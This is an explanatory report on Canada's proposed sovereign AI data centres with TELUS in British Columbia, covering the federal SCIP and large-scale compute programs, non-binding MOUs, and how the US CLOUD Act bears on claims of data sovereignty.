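# Canada's Sovereign AI Data Centre Project with TELUS

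## What Canada and TELUS announced in May 2026

On 11 May 2026 the Government of Canada and TELUS, a telecommunications company based in Vancouver, announced work on three AI data centres in British Columbia. Two were planned for Vancouver, and TELUS planned to expand an existing one in Kamloops. In November 2026 TELUS withdrew from both Vancouver sites, which the property developer Westbank intends to build with another partner. TELUS is continuing with the Kamloops expansion.

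### What an AI data centre does

A data centre is a building full of computers that people elsewhere use over a network. An AI data centre holds large numbers of GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed to draw images on screens. They suit AI because a model consists largely of simple multiplications, and a GPU can do thousands at once. The industry calls this processing capacity "compute", and TELUS sells it under the brand name Sovereign AI Factory. According to *Steel, concrete, and code*, BetaKit's news report on the May event, an AI factory differs from an ordinary data centre in that customers use it to train, tune and run AI models, not only to store and manage data.

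To train a model, a developer uses software that makes the model predict parts of a large body of text or other data, measures the error in each prediction, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the next one. A large training job repeats this for weeks on thousands of GPUs, which sit close together with very fast links between them because they must keep exchanging results. Tuning is a shorter round of the same process that fits an existing model to a particular job. Running a model, which engineers call "inference", produces an answer when someone types a question. Each answer takes very little compute compared with training, but questions arrive continually and users expect quick answers.

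Training can happen wherever power is cheap, but a data centre that runs models for users who want quick replies has some reason to be near them. Ken Sim, Vancouver's mayor at the time, made this case for building downtown in the press release that TELUS (2026) published on 11 May. He spoke of "ultra-low latency that only urban infrastructure can deliver", latency being the delay between a request and its reply. The claim that only urban infrastructure can deliver this is doubtful for most uses. Kamloops is about 350 kilometres from Vancouver by road, and a signal in optical fibre covers that distance in roughly two milliseconds, far less time than a chatbot takes to produce its first word.

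Developers give the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW), a unit of power, rather than in floor area or number of chips. Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner* explains that this is because the available electricity and cooling largely determine how much equipment a building can operate. Chips also change every few years, while the power connection stays. TELUS planned for over 60,000 GPUs and over 150 MW. That is about 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of the cooling and other electronics, compared with about 1,500 watts for a household space heater.

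"Sovereign", broadly, means that the compute is in Canada and under Canadian ownership or control, so that a foreign government or company cannot cut it off or gain access to it. At the announcement, Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, described infrastructure that would "function under Canadian law, free from the coercion of others". He told reporters that Canadians would still use foreign products such as ChatGPT, and that "sovereignty is not solitude". How much control is enough remains in dispute, partly because the chips in TELUS's plan come from Nvidia, an American company. Ottawa did not spell out an ownership test until late November, and McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, reported that the test applies strictly to a separate fund that subsidizes companies' compute bills.

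### Who was involved

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) is the federal department that runs the initiative under which the TELUS project came forward. The Government of Canada's web page *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* gives the initiative's aim as commercial projects of more than 100 MW that serve a broad range of Canadian clients. ISED picks promising proposals and negotiates with the companies behind them, but it does not build or own anything under the initiative. Solomon said that about 160 proposals had come in and that the TELUS one was the first he was announcing publicly.

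TELUS was to operate the data centres and sell the compute. It buys the chips itself and runs its own cloud service on them, which is a fairly expensive approach. *Ottawa will back Telus's AI data-centre expansion in B.C* (Hemmadi, 2026) contrasted this with the approach of Bell, a rival telecommunications company, which rents out its new AI data centres to specialist computing firms. Darren Entwistle, TELUS's chief executive for 26 years, presented the plan after he had announced his retirement. He said he would be cheering the project on "from the sidelines", according to *Telus and feds announce AI data cluster in B.C* (2026), a Canadian Press story published by meadowlakeNOW. He left at the end of June, seven weeks after the announcement, and Victor Dodig, a former chief executive of the bank CIBC, took over.

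Daily Hive's *Telus to build massive AI data centres at two Westbank properties* reports that Westbank, a Vancouver property developer, was TELUS's direct partner on the two city sites. One is M3, a six-storey office building in the Mount Pleasant neighbourhood that Westbank wants to convert. The other is 150 West Georgia, beside the BC Place stadium downtown, where it proposes a new building. When BetaKit asked TELUS how data centres would fit into dense neighbourhoods, TELUS passed the question to Westbank. Westbank answered that the sites were underused, that the projects would displace no housing, and that it planned to add soundproofing and art on the facades. TELUS was handling the Kamloops site without Westbank.

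Electricity comes from BC Hydro, which the province owns. The provincial government had considerable influence over the project because it rations power for new data centres and makes developers compete for it. Ravi Kahlon, the provincial minister of jobs and economic growth, spoke in favour of the project in May, as did Mayor Sim. However, the city council decides on rezonings, so the mayor's support at the launch did not amount to permission.

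### The two press releases

The government and TELUS each issued a press release on 11 May, under nearly the same title. Read together, they are surprisingly far apart.

The Government of Canada (2026) described the project conditionally, as a "proposed large-scale AI data centre project in British Columbia" that "would increase" the country's sovereign compute. Its release does not give the number of sites, their power capacity, the number of GPUs or any opening dates, and it does not mention Westbank. The government said it was engaging with the most promising proposals through non-binding memoranda of understanding (MOUs), in which the parties agree to explore a project without promising to carry it out. Under "Quick facts", the release states, "No funding has yet been committed or distributed."

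TELUS also used the word "proposed", once, and acknowledged that it, Westbank and the government were still "working together on the details". It then gave the schedule in definite terms. Kamloops "will come online later this year". M3 "will open at the end of 2026" and grow through 2028, 150 West Georgia will follow in 2029, and the cluster will pass 150 MW by 2032. TELUS promised more than 1,000 construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones, power that is 98 per cent renewable, and enough recycled heat for the equivalent of 150,000 homes. In a legal notice at the end, it warned of "significant risk" that results will differ materially from the plans, and listed regulatory decisions among the possible causes. Listed companies attach such notices routinely, so the warning does not suggest that TELUS had special doubts, though it later proved justified.

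On the day of the announcement, TELUS said it had secured an initial 85 MW from BC Hydro, a little over half of what the full cluster would need. Westbank had applied to the city in September 2025 to rezone M3, but by May the council had not yet sent the application to a public hearing, even though TELUS planned to open the building within eight months. Hemmadi, reporting the same day, gave the start date as the fourth quarter of 2027, a year later than TELUS did.

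BetaKit reported, based on documents from TELUS, that the downtown site at 150 West Georgia already had the municipal approval it needed. But in July, Daily Hive's *Telus-Westbank AI data centre decision punted until after Vancouver election* reported that Westbank had approval for an office tower there and had not filed an application for the data centre. The documents may have been referring to the tower's approval. If so, the largest of the three sites was at a much earlier stage than the launch suggested.

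TELUS's release described the $9 billion figure in two ways. Entwistle spoke of "injecting $9 billion into the Canadian economy", while elsewhere the sum is the "economic value" that the cluster will deliver to British Columbia once it is complete. BetaKit called it potential economic activity. A company's spending, the business that spending generates, and the net gain to a province can differ widely, and TELUS did not explain in the release how it had calculated the number. The figure is not the project's price, and The Canadian Press noted that nobody had published any costings.

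TELUS based its case for demand on its first AI factory, which it had opened in Rimouski, Quebec, in September 2025. The factory's capacity had sold out, and Entwistle called the demand "unprecedented". This is evidence that Canadian customers will pay for this kind of service, but weaker evidence that they will fill a much larger site. Rimouski initially had 500 GPUs, according to Hemmadi, while the British Columbia cluster was to hold over 60,000, more than 120 times as many. TELUS described the expansion as modular and driven by demand, which suggests that it could have slowed down if the customers had not come.

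Entwistle also told the audience that the cluster would have "enough processing power to run the world's most advanced AI models". The claim is believable and more modest than it sounds, because running a leading model takes far fewer chips than training one.

Some of the day's headlines were firmer than either release. iPhone in Canada titled its article *Telus and the Feds Agree to Build a Massive AI Data Centre* (2026). The headline over Hemmadi's article had Ottawa backing the expansion, but Hemmadi's first sentence had it only "in talks" to do so, with no final deal and no terms for any federal money. Neither release mentions a signature, so it is not clear from them whether the two sides had even signed an MOU. In November, *Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres* (Galea and Castaldo, 2026), published in the Globe and Mail, reported that they had signed one, with terms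 still to settle. Solomon's office described it to the reporters as a framework for exploring more compute capacity, a kind of document that leaves either party free to withdraw.

Solomon acknowledged the financial risk at the news conference. "We shouldn't sugar-coat it," he said. "Of course there's financial risks when people are investing billions of dollars." He cited the prime minister's view that Canada cannot be risk averse at the moment, and added that "we're going to take on an element of risk", though not at the expense of the country's values or of sustainability. It is unclear whom he meant by "we". The government had committed nothing, so on 11 May the financial risk lay with TELUS, Westbank and their lenders. Ottawa would share it only if it later agreed to provide support, such as buying compute for its own use, which Solomon had raised before as an option.

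The federal opposition parties criticized the announcement for opposite reasons. Ben Lobb, the Conservative critic for AI, dismissed it as "photo ops" and argued that data centres don't need tax dollars or government involvement, only the repeal of laws and taxes that hold projects back. Avi Lewis, leader of the New Democratic Party, wanted more government involvement, calling for a pause on all new AI data centres until federal rules were in place. He said the country should be building affordable homes and a clean electricity grid instead.

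### Timeline

- November 2025: In Budget 2025 the federal government empowers Solomon to negotiate non-binding MOUs with companies that build data centres.
- 15 January to 15 February 2026: ISED takes proposals for sovereign AI data centres of more than 100 MW.
- February 2026: BC Hydro opens a competition for up to 400 MW of power for new data centre projects across the province.
- 15 April 2026: Ottawa opens applications for a separate program to build a public supercomputer, as announced in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026).
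- 11 May 2026: Solomon and Entwistle announce the three sites in British Columbia.
- June 2026: The government publishes its AI for All strategy, and at the end of the month Entwistle retires.
- 14 and 21 July 2026: Vancouver's council sends the M3 rezoning to a public hearing, then reverses itself a week later.
- 14 November 2026: Daily Hive reports that TELUS has left both Vancouver projects, and both companies confirm it.
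- 18 November 2026: Jäger (2026), in *Vancouver city council votes unanimously to 'address the risks'*, reports the new council's vote on AI data centres.
- 26 November 2026: Solomon announces that the AI Compute Access Fund will pay its highest subsidy only for compute from Canadian-owned and -controlled providers.
- Early December 2026: TELUS is expanding Kamloops, and M3 awaits the further public consultation that Dellplain (2026), in *Council attempts to tackle the many unknowns*, described in late November.

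## Two federal programs for AI computing capacity

On 15 April 2026, less than four weeks before the TELUS announcement, ISED opened applications for the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP), which offers about $890 million to build and run one public supercomputer. The TELUS project came through a different program, "Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres" (the large-scale initiative), which is for commercial data centres.

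Some press coverage confused the two programs. Cartt.ca, a trade publication on Canadian telecommunications, wrote that the large-scale initiative included a proposed investment of $925.6 million over five years, which is SCIP's budget. The Canadian Press story on meadowlakeNOW associated the initiative with $2 billion, the original size of the government's whole compute strategy. Ottawa had not set aside a large sum for projects like the TELUS one, though a reader of either story could easily conclude that it had. The programs are easy to confuse because the same department runs both, both drew on Budget 2025, and both have "sovereign" in their names.

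### The Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy

In its April 2024 budget the federal government set aside $2 billion over five years for compute. That December it published the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which divided the money among three parts:

- Private investment: up to $700 million, awarded through a competition called the AI Compute Challenge, for companies and public-private partnerships that expand Canadian data centres.
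- Public supercomputing: up to $1 billion. About $700 million of this was for the new supercomputer that became SCIP, and up to $200 million was for quick improvements to existing public machines. A smaller amount was for a secure government facility.
- The AI Compute Access Fund: up to $300 million to subsidize what Canadian companies pay for compute.

Two of these budgets have since grown. Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada needs a builder for one of the world’s most powerful supercomputers*, reported that Budget 2025 raised SCIP to $925.6 million. In November 2026 the government added $700 million to the Access Fund, which brought it to $1 billion, according to Potter (2026), in *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds*. The first call for applications after the top-up is for health and life sciences. (Three unrelated sums of about $700 million therefore turn up in the coverage: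 the Compute Challenge, the supercomputer's first budget and this top-up.)

The large-scale initiative is newer than the strategy. Like the AI Compute Challenge, it aims largely to get private companies to build computing capacity, but ISED treats the two as separate. On the initiative's intake form, the Government of Canada told applicants that it might refer projects outside the initiative's scope to the Compute Challenge. It also asked them to list any dealings with other federal programs and gave SCIP as an example, which indicates that SCIP is separate from the initiative.

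### SCIP and its supercomputer

SCIP is a response to a shortage of large computers for research. Hemmadi noted that none of the world's 50 most powerful supercomputers was in Canada as of November 2025. Simon Fraser University's Fir system, which launched in September 2025 with $80 million in public funding, ranked 78th. Britain put £225 million into Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that ranked 11th when it launched in July 2025.

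SCIP's $890 million is roughly twice the British sum, but it has to cover design, construction and years of operation, and the price of advanced GPUs has risen sharply. Because prices are so unstable, ISED did not require a specific number of GPUs. It encouraged applicants to include as many as they could while meeting the schedule.

The funding covers seven fiscal years from 2026-27, according to ISED's web page *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*. Federal fiscal years end on 31 March, so the funding ends in March 2033. ISED wants the winner to offer "significant" service about 18 months after signing a contract. If the two sides signed in January 2027, that service would begin in mid-2028, leaving less than five years of funded operation. This timeline is a constraint because AI chips age quickly. ISED asked applicants how they would replace hardware over time and what the equipment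 would be worth when the funding ends.

Even SCIP's funding is not yet guaranteed. ISED's *Program guide* lists the amount as "up to approximately $890 million", subject to Parliament's approval. The government has no obligation to pay an applicant until it signs a contribution agreement, a contract under which a federal department pays the eligible costs of a recipient's project.

#### Two layers

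ISED divided the work between an Infrastructure Build Layer and a National Service Layer. The organization that wins the Build Layer will design, build and run the machine, including its hardware, data centre and system software. The Service Layer provider will help people use it.

Suppose a university biologist wants to train a model on protein data. The Service Layer provider would decide how much computing time the project gets, open an account, offer training and advise on managing the data. The Build Layer organization would store the files, queue the job and fix any faults. The two would share responsibility for cybersecurity, research software and the rules for access.

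All of the $890 million is for the Build Layer, and ISED will choose the service provider separately. Budget 2025 gave SCIP about $36 million more than the $890 million. Some of the difference is presumably for the Service Layer, but the two figures cover different years and are not directly comparable.

#### Who could apply

Only a not-for-profit organization or a post-secondary institution, incorporated in Canada, could lead an application for SCIP funding, so TELUS could not have applied in its own name. For-profit companies could take part as members of a consortium led by an eligible organization.

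"Public" here refers to the funding and the users. ISED does not plan to own the supercomputer. It requires Canadian organizations to own the core equipment or control it by contract, and was willing to consider leased equipment. Researchers are the main users, but applicants also had to plan a share of the machine's time for companies doing research and development. Companies may pay for that time, and ISED wants the revenue to go back into running and expanding the system.

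Universities had been looking for partners well before the call opened. In *Laying the groundwork for Canada’s AI and data sovereignty* (2025), Queen's University announced an MOU with Bell to propose a supercomputing facility in Kingston, Ontario. Queen's later joined Simon Fraser University, in British Columbia, to pursue SCIP funding. Under their plan, Queen's would host a machine meant to rank among the world's ten fastest, according to The Queen's Journal's *Queen’s, Simon Fraser University partner on bid for national supercomputing system*. It is unclear whether Bell remained a partner in the joint bid.

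The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a federally funded non-profit that pools computing power from universities, has also expressed interest in SCIP. Its existing work would make it a natural candidate for the Service Layer too.

#### How ISED scores the applications

To pass the initial screening, an applicant must be an eligible kind of organization and have proved its legal status, and its proposed system must stay under Canadian control throughout its life. ISED then scores the applications that pass, giving 60 per cent of the weight to technical execution and 40 per cent to the program's priorities. Experts from Canada and abroad advise on the assessment.

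The technical score has 21 categories. Several test whether the applicant could get GPUs running soon: a deployment plan with dates, chips secured through purchase orders or a supplier's guarantee, a building with power and cooling ready, and a record of similar projects. Others cover the machine's performance, room for expansion, energy efficiency, security and software, and the applicant's understanding of what researchers need to run on it.

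The 40 per cent for priorities covers five areas:

- more computing capacity
- speed of delivery
- room for later expansion
- sovereignty and governance, which includes Indigenous participation
- economic impact, which includes the use of Canadian technology, access for companies, outside funding and careful spending of public money

Thirteen of the 21 technical categories count again toward the priorities score. The scores for capacity, speed and expansion are based entirely on these repeated categories. ISED did not publish a weight for each category, so outsiders cannot work out how much the double counting matters. It should help a bidder that has a powered building and chips on order, perhaps at the expense of one with a stronger research plan but an undeveloped site.

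#### Has ISED chosen a winner?

Applications closed on 1 June 2026. In its *SCIP Call for Applications* (2026), slides for a May webinar, ISED said it envisaged one recipient, which could be a consortium, and expected to notify it in the fall of 2026. ISED's program page still named no winner on 7 November, and no announcement seems to have followed by early December. ISED still had time to meet its schedule, since fall lasts until 21 December, and it could notify the winner some time before telling the public.

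### The large-scale initiative

Under SCIP, the government offers a known sum for one machine, but the large-scale initiative began with no such offer. Budget 2025 gave Solomon only a mandate to negotiate MOUs for a limited number of projects. ISED accepted proposals for one month, ending on 15 February 2026. "Qualifying Canadian firms and consortia" could apply, so companies could lead projects under this initiative.

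Projects had to have "total planned capacities" of more than 100 MW, which TELUS met only by combining its three sites. According to BetaKit, TELUS planned up to 25 MW in Kamloops, 26 MW at M3 and up to 100 MW at 150 West Georgia, for a total of about 151 MW. With the two Vancouver sites gone, TELUS is left with a quarter of the minimum. ISED did not explain in the call what happens to a project that shrinks after selection, so it is uncertain whether Kamloops alone still has a place in the initiative.

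If all of the roughly 160 proposals met the threshold, they would need more than 16,000 MW in total. By comparison, BC Hydro's competition for new data centres offered 400 MW for all of British Columbia. Most of the proposals probably have no chance of going ahead, even with Ottawa's support.

#### The criteria and the intake form

The Government of Canada listed seven criteria on the initiative's web page, without weights. It added that it would prefer projects with a clear path to completion, Indigenous participation, low environmental impact, and Canadian partners and suppliers. The intake form has a different order, but its questions match the criteria fairly well:

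- Economic and ecosystem benefit: jobs during and after construction, exports, intellectual property that stays in Canada, and service to Canadian clients.
- Indigenous participation: ownership, joint development or other economic opportunities for Indigenous communities, and the applicant's steps to consult those whom the project may affect.
- Sovereignty factors: who owns the facility, who has control of it and access to its data, and whether all the data stays in Canada.
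- Energy considerations: how much power the project needs, the sources and their carbon intensity, and the applicant's progress in securing it. Related questions cover water use, noise and the disposal of old equipment.
- Performance capabilities: the electrical load of the computers, the number and type of GPUs, the capacity of the network, and the "tier" rating, an industry grade for how well a data centre can keep running through faults and repairs.
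- Readiness level: the stage of the project, its milestones, its zoning and permits, its suppliers and tenants, and whether the schedule allows for late deliveries.
- Project cost and structure: the total capital cost, the part of it that goes to computing equipment, the lenders and investors, and any provincial support.

ISED also asked applicants what they wanted from the federal government, why they needed it, and how they would proceed without federal funding. According to the law firm Torys (2026), ISED left the form of federal involvement open and invited companies to suggest one. An applicant could ask, for example, for a loan, a purchase commitment, or help with other parts of government. By submitting the form, applicants agreed to let ISED share it with bodies such as the Canada Infrastructure Bank and Export Development Canada, which have their own money to lend.

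The form is short, considering that the projects can cost billions of dollars. Most written answers are limited to 3,000 characters, roughly a page, and ISED told applicants that it would use AI to help summarize them. SCIP applicants had to attach engineering documents, a detailed project plan and evidence of their power supply. Applicants to the large-scale initiative did not have to attach any of these at the start, although ISED could request more documents later.

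A brief form is reasonable for a first look at 160 proposals, but it gave ISED limited information on some important points. One yes-or-no question was whether the site was "zoned and permitted" or that process was underway. A company with a building permit and one that had only just applied for rezoning would both answer "yes". Westbank had already applied to rezone M3, so a "yes" for M3 would have been accurate in February. The right answer for 150 West Georgia was less obvious, because Westbank's approval there was for an office tower. The form has a similar question about electricity, where an agreement still under negotiation also counts as a "yes".

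TELUS's answers are not public, and ISED may have looked into the zoning later. But when the department publicly named the project, neither Vancouver site had permission for what TELUS and Westbank wanted to build.

### What an MOU commits each side to

A company that did well in the process could expect an MOU. Torys noted in January that the government had said the MOU would be non-binding but had given few other details about its contents.

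"Non-binding" means neither side can sue to make the other carry out the project. Ottawa does not have to lend money, buy compute or guarantee debt, and the company does not have to build anything. Applicants also agreed on the form to bear their own project costs at their "sole risk", so a company that spends money hoping for federal support cannot claim it back under the initiative. Non-binding MOUs sometimes contain a few binding clauses, usually on confidentiality, but these rarely affect whether a project goes ahead.

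The understanding between TELUS and Ottawa also placed no duty on outside parties, so it did not require BC Hydro to supply power or Vancouver's council to approve a rezoning.

An MOU can still benefit both sides. It gives a company a reason to keep meeting with officials who may be able to arrange support, and helps it show lenders and customers that the government takes the project seriously. It also gives Ottawa a project to announce. But these benefits depend on both sides staying interested, and they can't replace a signed customer contract when a company is deciding whether to order thousands of GPUs.

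#### Did TELUS sign one?

In May, the Government of Canada's release did not mention a signature and Hemmadi reported only talks, but iPhone in Canada (2026) reported on the same day that the two sides had signed an MOU to explore the project.

Galea and Castaldo's November report of a signed MOU is very likely right, because Solomon's office responded to them by describing the document. If there had been no MOU, the office would have had good reason to correct the reporters, particularly in the week that the project lost two of its three sites. Neither of the May releases contains a denial.

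The signing date is less certain because only iPhone in Canada puts it on or before 11 May. It is also unclear whether the MOU still applies to Kamloops and which terms the two sides still had to settle in November. The most likely unsettled term is what Ottawa would contribute.

### Other projects in the process

Solomon called the TELUS project the first he was announcing publicly, which implied that ISED was talking to other companies. However, the government has not published a list of the roughly 160 applicants, and it does not appear to have named a second project under the initiative by early December.

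On 14 September 2026, Bell Canada (2026) announced a non-binding MOU with the Government of Saskatchewan to expand its AI data centres in the province to as much as 1.2 gigawatts (1,200 MW), about eight times the size of the TELUS plan. Bell may also have applied to the federal initiative, as any qualifying Canadian company could, but a provincial MOU is not evidence that it did.

In its November 2026 budget, the federal government also pledged 500 MW of sovereign compute, which Nichols (2026) discusses in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*. The TELUS cluster at full size would have been less than a third of that, and the Kamloops site is 5 per cent of it.

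The table compares the two programs as they stood in early December 2026.

| | SCIP | Large-scale initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One public supercomputer for research | Commercial AI data centres, each project above 100 MW in total |
| Owner | A consortium, university or non-profit, with Canadian ownership or control of the core equipment | The companies that propose the projects |
| Users | Researchers, and companies doing research and development | A broad range of Canadian clients |
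| Money | Up to about $890 million over seven fiscal years, if Parliament approves it | No set amount; none committed as of 11 May 2026 |
| Status | Applications closed 1 June 2026; no winner named as of 7 November | Call closed 15 February 2026; TELUS is the only applicant named, and has since left two of its three sites |

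## What makes a data centre sovereign

SCIP and the large-scale initiative are both for "sovereign" compute, but the federal government has defined sovereignty in conflicting ways. Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing from the department that runs the government's computer systems, defines it as Ottawa's ability to manage and protect its systems and data wherever the technology comes from. The Government of Canada's *Digital sovereignty* (2026), a public web page, defines it as Canada staying in control "instead of relying on foreign companies, foreign systems or foreign laws". The first definition allows a data centre full of American chips to be sovereign, but the second rules out TELUS's data centre.

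The AI for All strategy of June 2026 did not resolve the conflict. HPK (2026), in *Canada’s AI Supposed Strategy*, a post on a copyright-law blog, complained that the strategy has no legal or technical definition of "sovereign". But one sentence in ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* comes fairly close to a definition, calling for infrastructure that operates under Canadian control and law and doesn't depend on platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw.

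### The layers of control

An operator can control some parts of a data centre and not others, so it is easier to judge sovereignty one layer at a time:

- **Location of the data:** whether the operator stores and processes it in Canada. Lawyers call this data residency.
- **The building:** who owns it and could sell it or end the lease.
- **The equipment:** who owns the GPUs. Some data centres only rent out space and power, and the tenants bring their own chips.
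- **Daily operation:** who has the administrator accounts, and can therefore read files, stop a job or lock out a customer.
- **The law:** which governments can order the operator to hand over data or stop serving a customer.
- **The software:** who writes and licenses the programs that run the chips, and could withhold updates.
- **The supply of chips:** who makes them, and whose government could block their export.

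Location is the easiest layer of sovereignty for a company to arrange, but it is little evidence that the others are in place. In *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, a report for the Balsillie School of International Affairs, the Canadian trade lawyer Barry Appleton (2026) treats location as necessary but insufficient and sets four further conditions for a sovereign cloud service. Foreign law must not be able to compel the provider to disclose Canadian data without Canada's authorization. The people who run the system must answer to Canadian law, and no foreign parent company may overrule them. Canadian customers or authorities must hold the encryption keys for sensitive data. Canadian institutions must be able to audit the service and enforce the rules. Appleton does not require Canadian chips.

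### What the federal programs require

The table compares the two programs with a third federal process, Shared Services Canada's plan to buy cloud services for the government's own use. Shared Services Canada's *Request for Information* sets a much stricter test.

| Layer | SCIP | Large-scale initiative | Government cloud purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of data | Applicants must "prioritize" keeping data in Canada | ISED asks whether all the data will be in Canada | Data must stay exclusively in Canada |
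| Ownership | Canadian entities must own the core equipment or control it by contract, throughout the facility's life | ISED asks whether a Canadian-controlled organization will have majority control | Only small and medium-sized businesses may bid |
| Operation | Canadian organizations must decide who uses the machine and for what | ISED asks who will control the facility and its data, or have access to them | The provider must keep control of the service at all times |
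| Foreign law | Applicants explain how they will manage cross-border legal problems | No direct question | No foreign government may have power to compel the provider or its ultimate parent to act without Canada's consent |
| Software and chips | Foreign-made parts allowed, with limits on dependence where possible | ISED asks about Canadian vendors | Not specified in the notice |

SCIP's program guide is ambiguous about whether a foreign party may ever be able to restrict the machine on its own. In one passage, ISED asks for safeguards that "limit instances" in which this could happen, and in another it asks for safeguards to ensure that it cannot. Torys' *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026) relies on the weaker wording, along with the word "prioritize", to conclude that the program leaves room for some non-Canadian involvement. That may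 be right, but a cautious applicant would plan for the stricter wording.

ISED also wants the Canadian organization in charge to have enough expertise to check its suppliers' work. The guide's example is access to a supplier's proprietary code under a confidentiality agreement, so that Canadian experts can review changes to software or firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware). This condition is demanding because it gives the buyer some control over equipment that someone else designed.

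The intake form for the large-scale initiative lists the sovereignty factors as questions, without stating a pass mark. Applicants may justify any "no" answer in up to 1,500 characters. The Government of Canada also asks for the applicant's parent company, the percentage each shareholder owns and the applicant's operations abroad. ISED could work out much of a company's foreign exposure from these answers, but it does not directly ask whether a foreign government could compel the company to disclose data.

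A fall 2025 Treasury Board paper helps explain why the government is stricter about its own cloud services. According to CFJC Today's *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts* (2025), the paper warned that Ottawa can keep full legal control only if it runs a service itself or uses providers that operate entirely under Canadian jurisdiction.

### The US CLOUD Act

The foreign law Canadians discuss most in this context is the American CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). Congress passed it in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over a customer's emails stored on servers in Ireland. The Act requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States.

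Fekete and Salloum (2025), in *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*, point out that the Act gives investigators no general power to browse through cloud services. Michael Fekete and John Salloum are lawyers at the Canadian firm Osler. Their account and Appleton's together give the following steps:

1. US investigators suspect a crime that American courts can try. To get the contents of files or messages, they must show a judge probable cause and specify the types of data they want. A subpoena or similar order can be enough for other records, such as a subscriber's details.
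2. They serve the order on a provider. The Act covers companies that offer communication services, and those that offer the public storage or processing over a network. Renting out GPUs appears to fit the second category.
3. The provider must be within the jurisdiction of US courts. An American company is. A foreign company can be too, if it has "minimum contacts" with the United States, which roughly means that it has deliberately done business there.
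4. The provider must have possession, custody or control of the data.
5. The provider complies or goes to court. It can argue that disclosure would break another country's law, and the judge may then cancel or narrow the order.

The last step offers uncertain protection. Appleton cites 1980s cases involving the Bank of Nova Scotia that established that US courts will use large fines to enforce a subpoena, even when complying violates foreign law.

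The fourth step is the hardest to apply because the Act doesn't define "possession, custody, or control". *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), an American law article, tries to supply a definition. Possession and custody are fairly intuitive and cover data the company itself holds, but "control" can extend to data that another company holds. According to Appleton, US courts ask whether the company that receives the order can in practice obtain the data, even from a separate company in the same corporate group. *Data sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (2026), by BLG, another Canadian law firm, considers whether an American parent substantially controls its subsidiary's operations and has a sufficient hold on the data.

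On either reading, storing data in Canada isn't enough to make a data centre sovereign. If an administrator in Seattle can copy a file from a server in Calgary, the administrator's company probably controls that file.

#### A US-owned operator

Suppose a Calgary hospital trains a model on patient records, using GPUs rented from the Canadian subsidiary of an American cloud company. All the equipment is in Calgary. US prosecutors investigating billing fraud believe the records contain evidence, so they obtain a warrant and serve it on the parent company in Seattle.

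The parent is clearly within US jurisdiction. It manages the subsidiary's systems from Seattle and can retrieve the records, so it controls them. It must hand them over unless it persuades an American judge that Canadian privacy law should prevail. No Canadian judge has to approve the order, and the hospital might not find out about it.

The hospital could protect its stored files by encrypting them and keeping the only keys. The company could then hand over only unreadable data, and the Act would not require it to decrypt the files. Encryption protects AI work less well, because GPUs normally need readable data to train a model. The Government of Canada acknowledged in an older white paper on cloud services that an unencrypted copy exists temporarily while an application processes the data. Fekete and Salloum suggest confidential computing, which isolates data inside the hardware during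 processing so that the operator cannot see it.

#### A Canadian-owned operator

BLG concludes that a company wholly owned and managed in Canada will "generally" fall outside the Act. If the hospital rented from such a company, and the company also had no staff, customers or offices in the United States, the prosecutors would have to send a request to Ottawa under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty. Canadian officials would review it, and a Canadian judge would decide whether to order the company to produce the records.

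If the company opens an American subsidiary, the answer becomes less clear. The prosecutors could serve the subsidiary, which would have to comply if it could obtain the records. They could also serve the Canadian parent, arguing that its American business gives the court jurisdiction over it. The parent could respond that it lacked sufficient contacts with the United States, but Canadian ownership alone would not be a defence.

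US courts have sometimes found jurisdiction over companies with quite limited ties to the United States. *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites *Plixer v. Scrutinizer*, in which a US court found jurisdiction over a German company because its website served American customers, even though the company had no US office or employees. *Plixer* was a civil trademark dispute, so it does not establish how a court would treat a criminal warrant for data in Canada.

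Canada and the United States have been negotiating an agreement since 2022 that would let each country's investigators send requests directly to the other's providers. The talks were still under way in March 2026, according to Appleton, who wants Ottawa to suspend them because such requests would bypass Canadian courts.

### Testing TELUS's claim

In its May press release, TELUS described its AI factories as infrastructure "owned, operated, and governed entirely within Canada". The claim is strongest for the physical layers. TELUS promises on its *Sovereign AI Factory* product page that all storage and processing will stay in the country, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. Data can still leave Canada on the way to a data centre, because internet traffic between two Canadian addresses sometimes passes through the United States. TELUS offers access over its own fibre network, which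 should reduce that risk for customers who use it.

The Kamloops building is an existing TELUS data centre, and TELUS buys its own GPUs. TELUS did not specify in the release who would own the two Vancouver buildings. Now that it has left those projects, its claim about the British Columbia cluster depends on Kamloops.

On daily operation, TELUS advertises "zero foreign access". If this means that nobody outside Canada can log in to the system, it is a valuable safeguard and would help TELUS argue in court that its American subsidiary has no control over the data in Kamloops. But if customers take it to mean that no foreign government could ever compel TELUS to disclose their data, they are relying on something TELUS cannot guarantee.

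TELUS does a lot of business in the United States. Its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, and its TELUS Digital division has a Las Vegas subsidiary with more than 1,600 employees. In May 2025 the division bought Gerent, an American software consultancy. Appleton considers these ties together and argues that the threshold for US jurisdiction is remarkably low for companies like TELUS.

Those ties probably differ in importance. The stock listing is a weak basis for a warrant about a hospital's files in Kamloops, since the files are unrelated to the sale of shares. The Las Vegas subsidiary gives prosecutors a company they can serve directly, but they would still have to show that it can obtain the files. A TELUS customer therefore faces a real risk, but a lower one than a customer of an American cloud company that manages its Canadian servers from head office.

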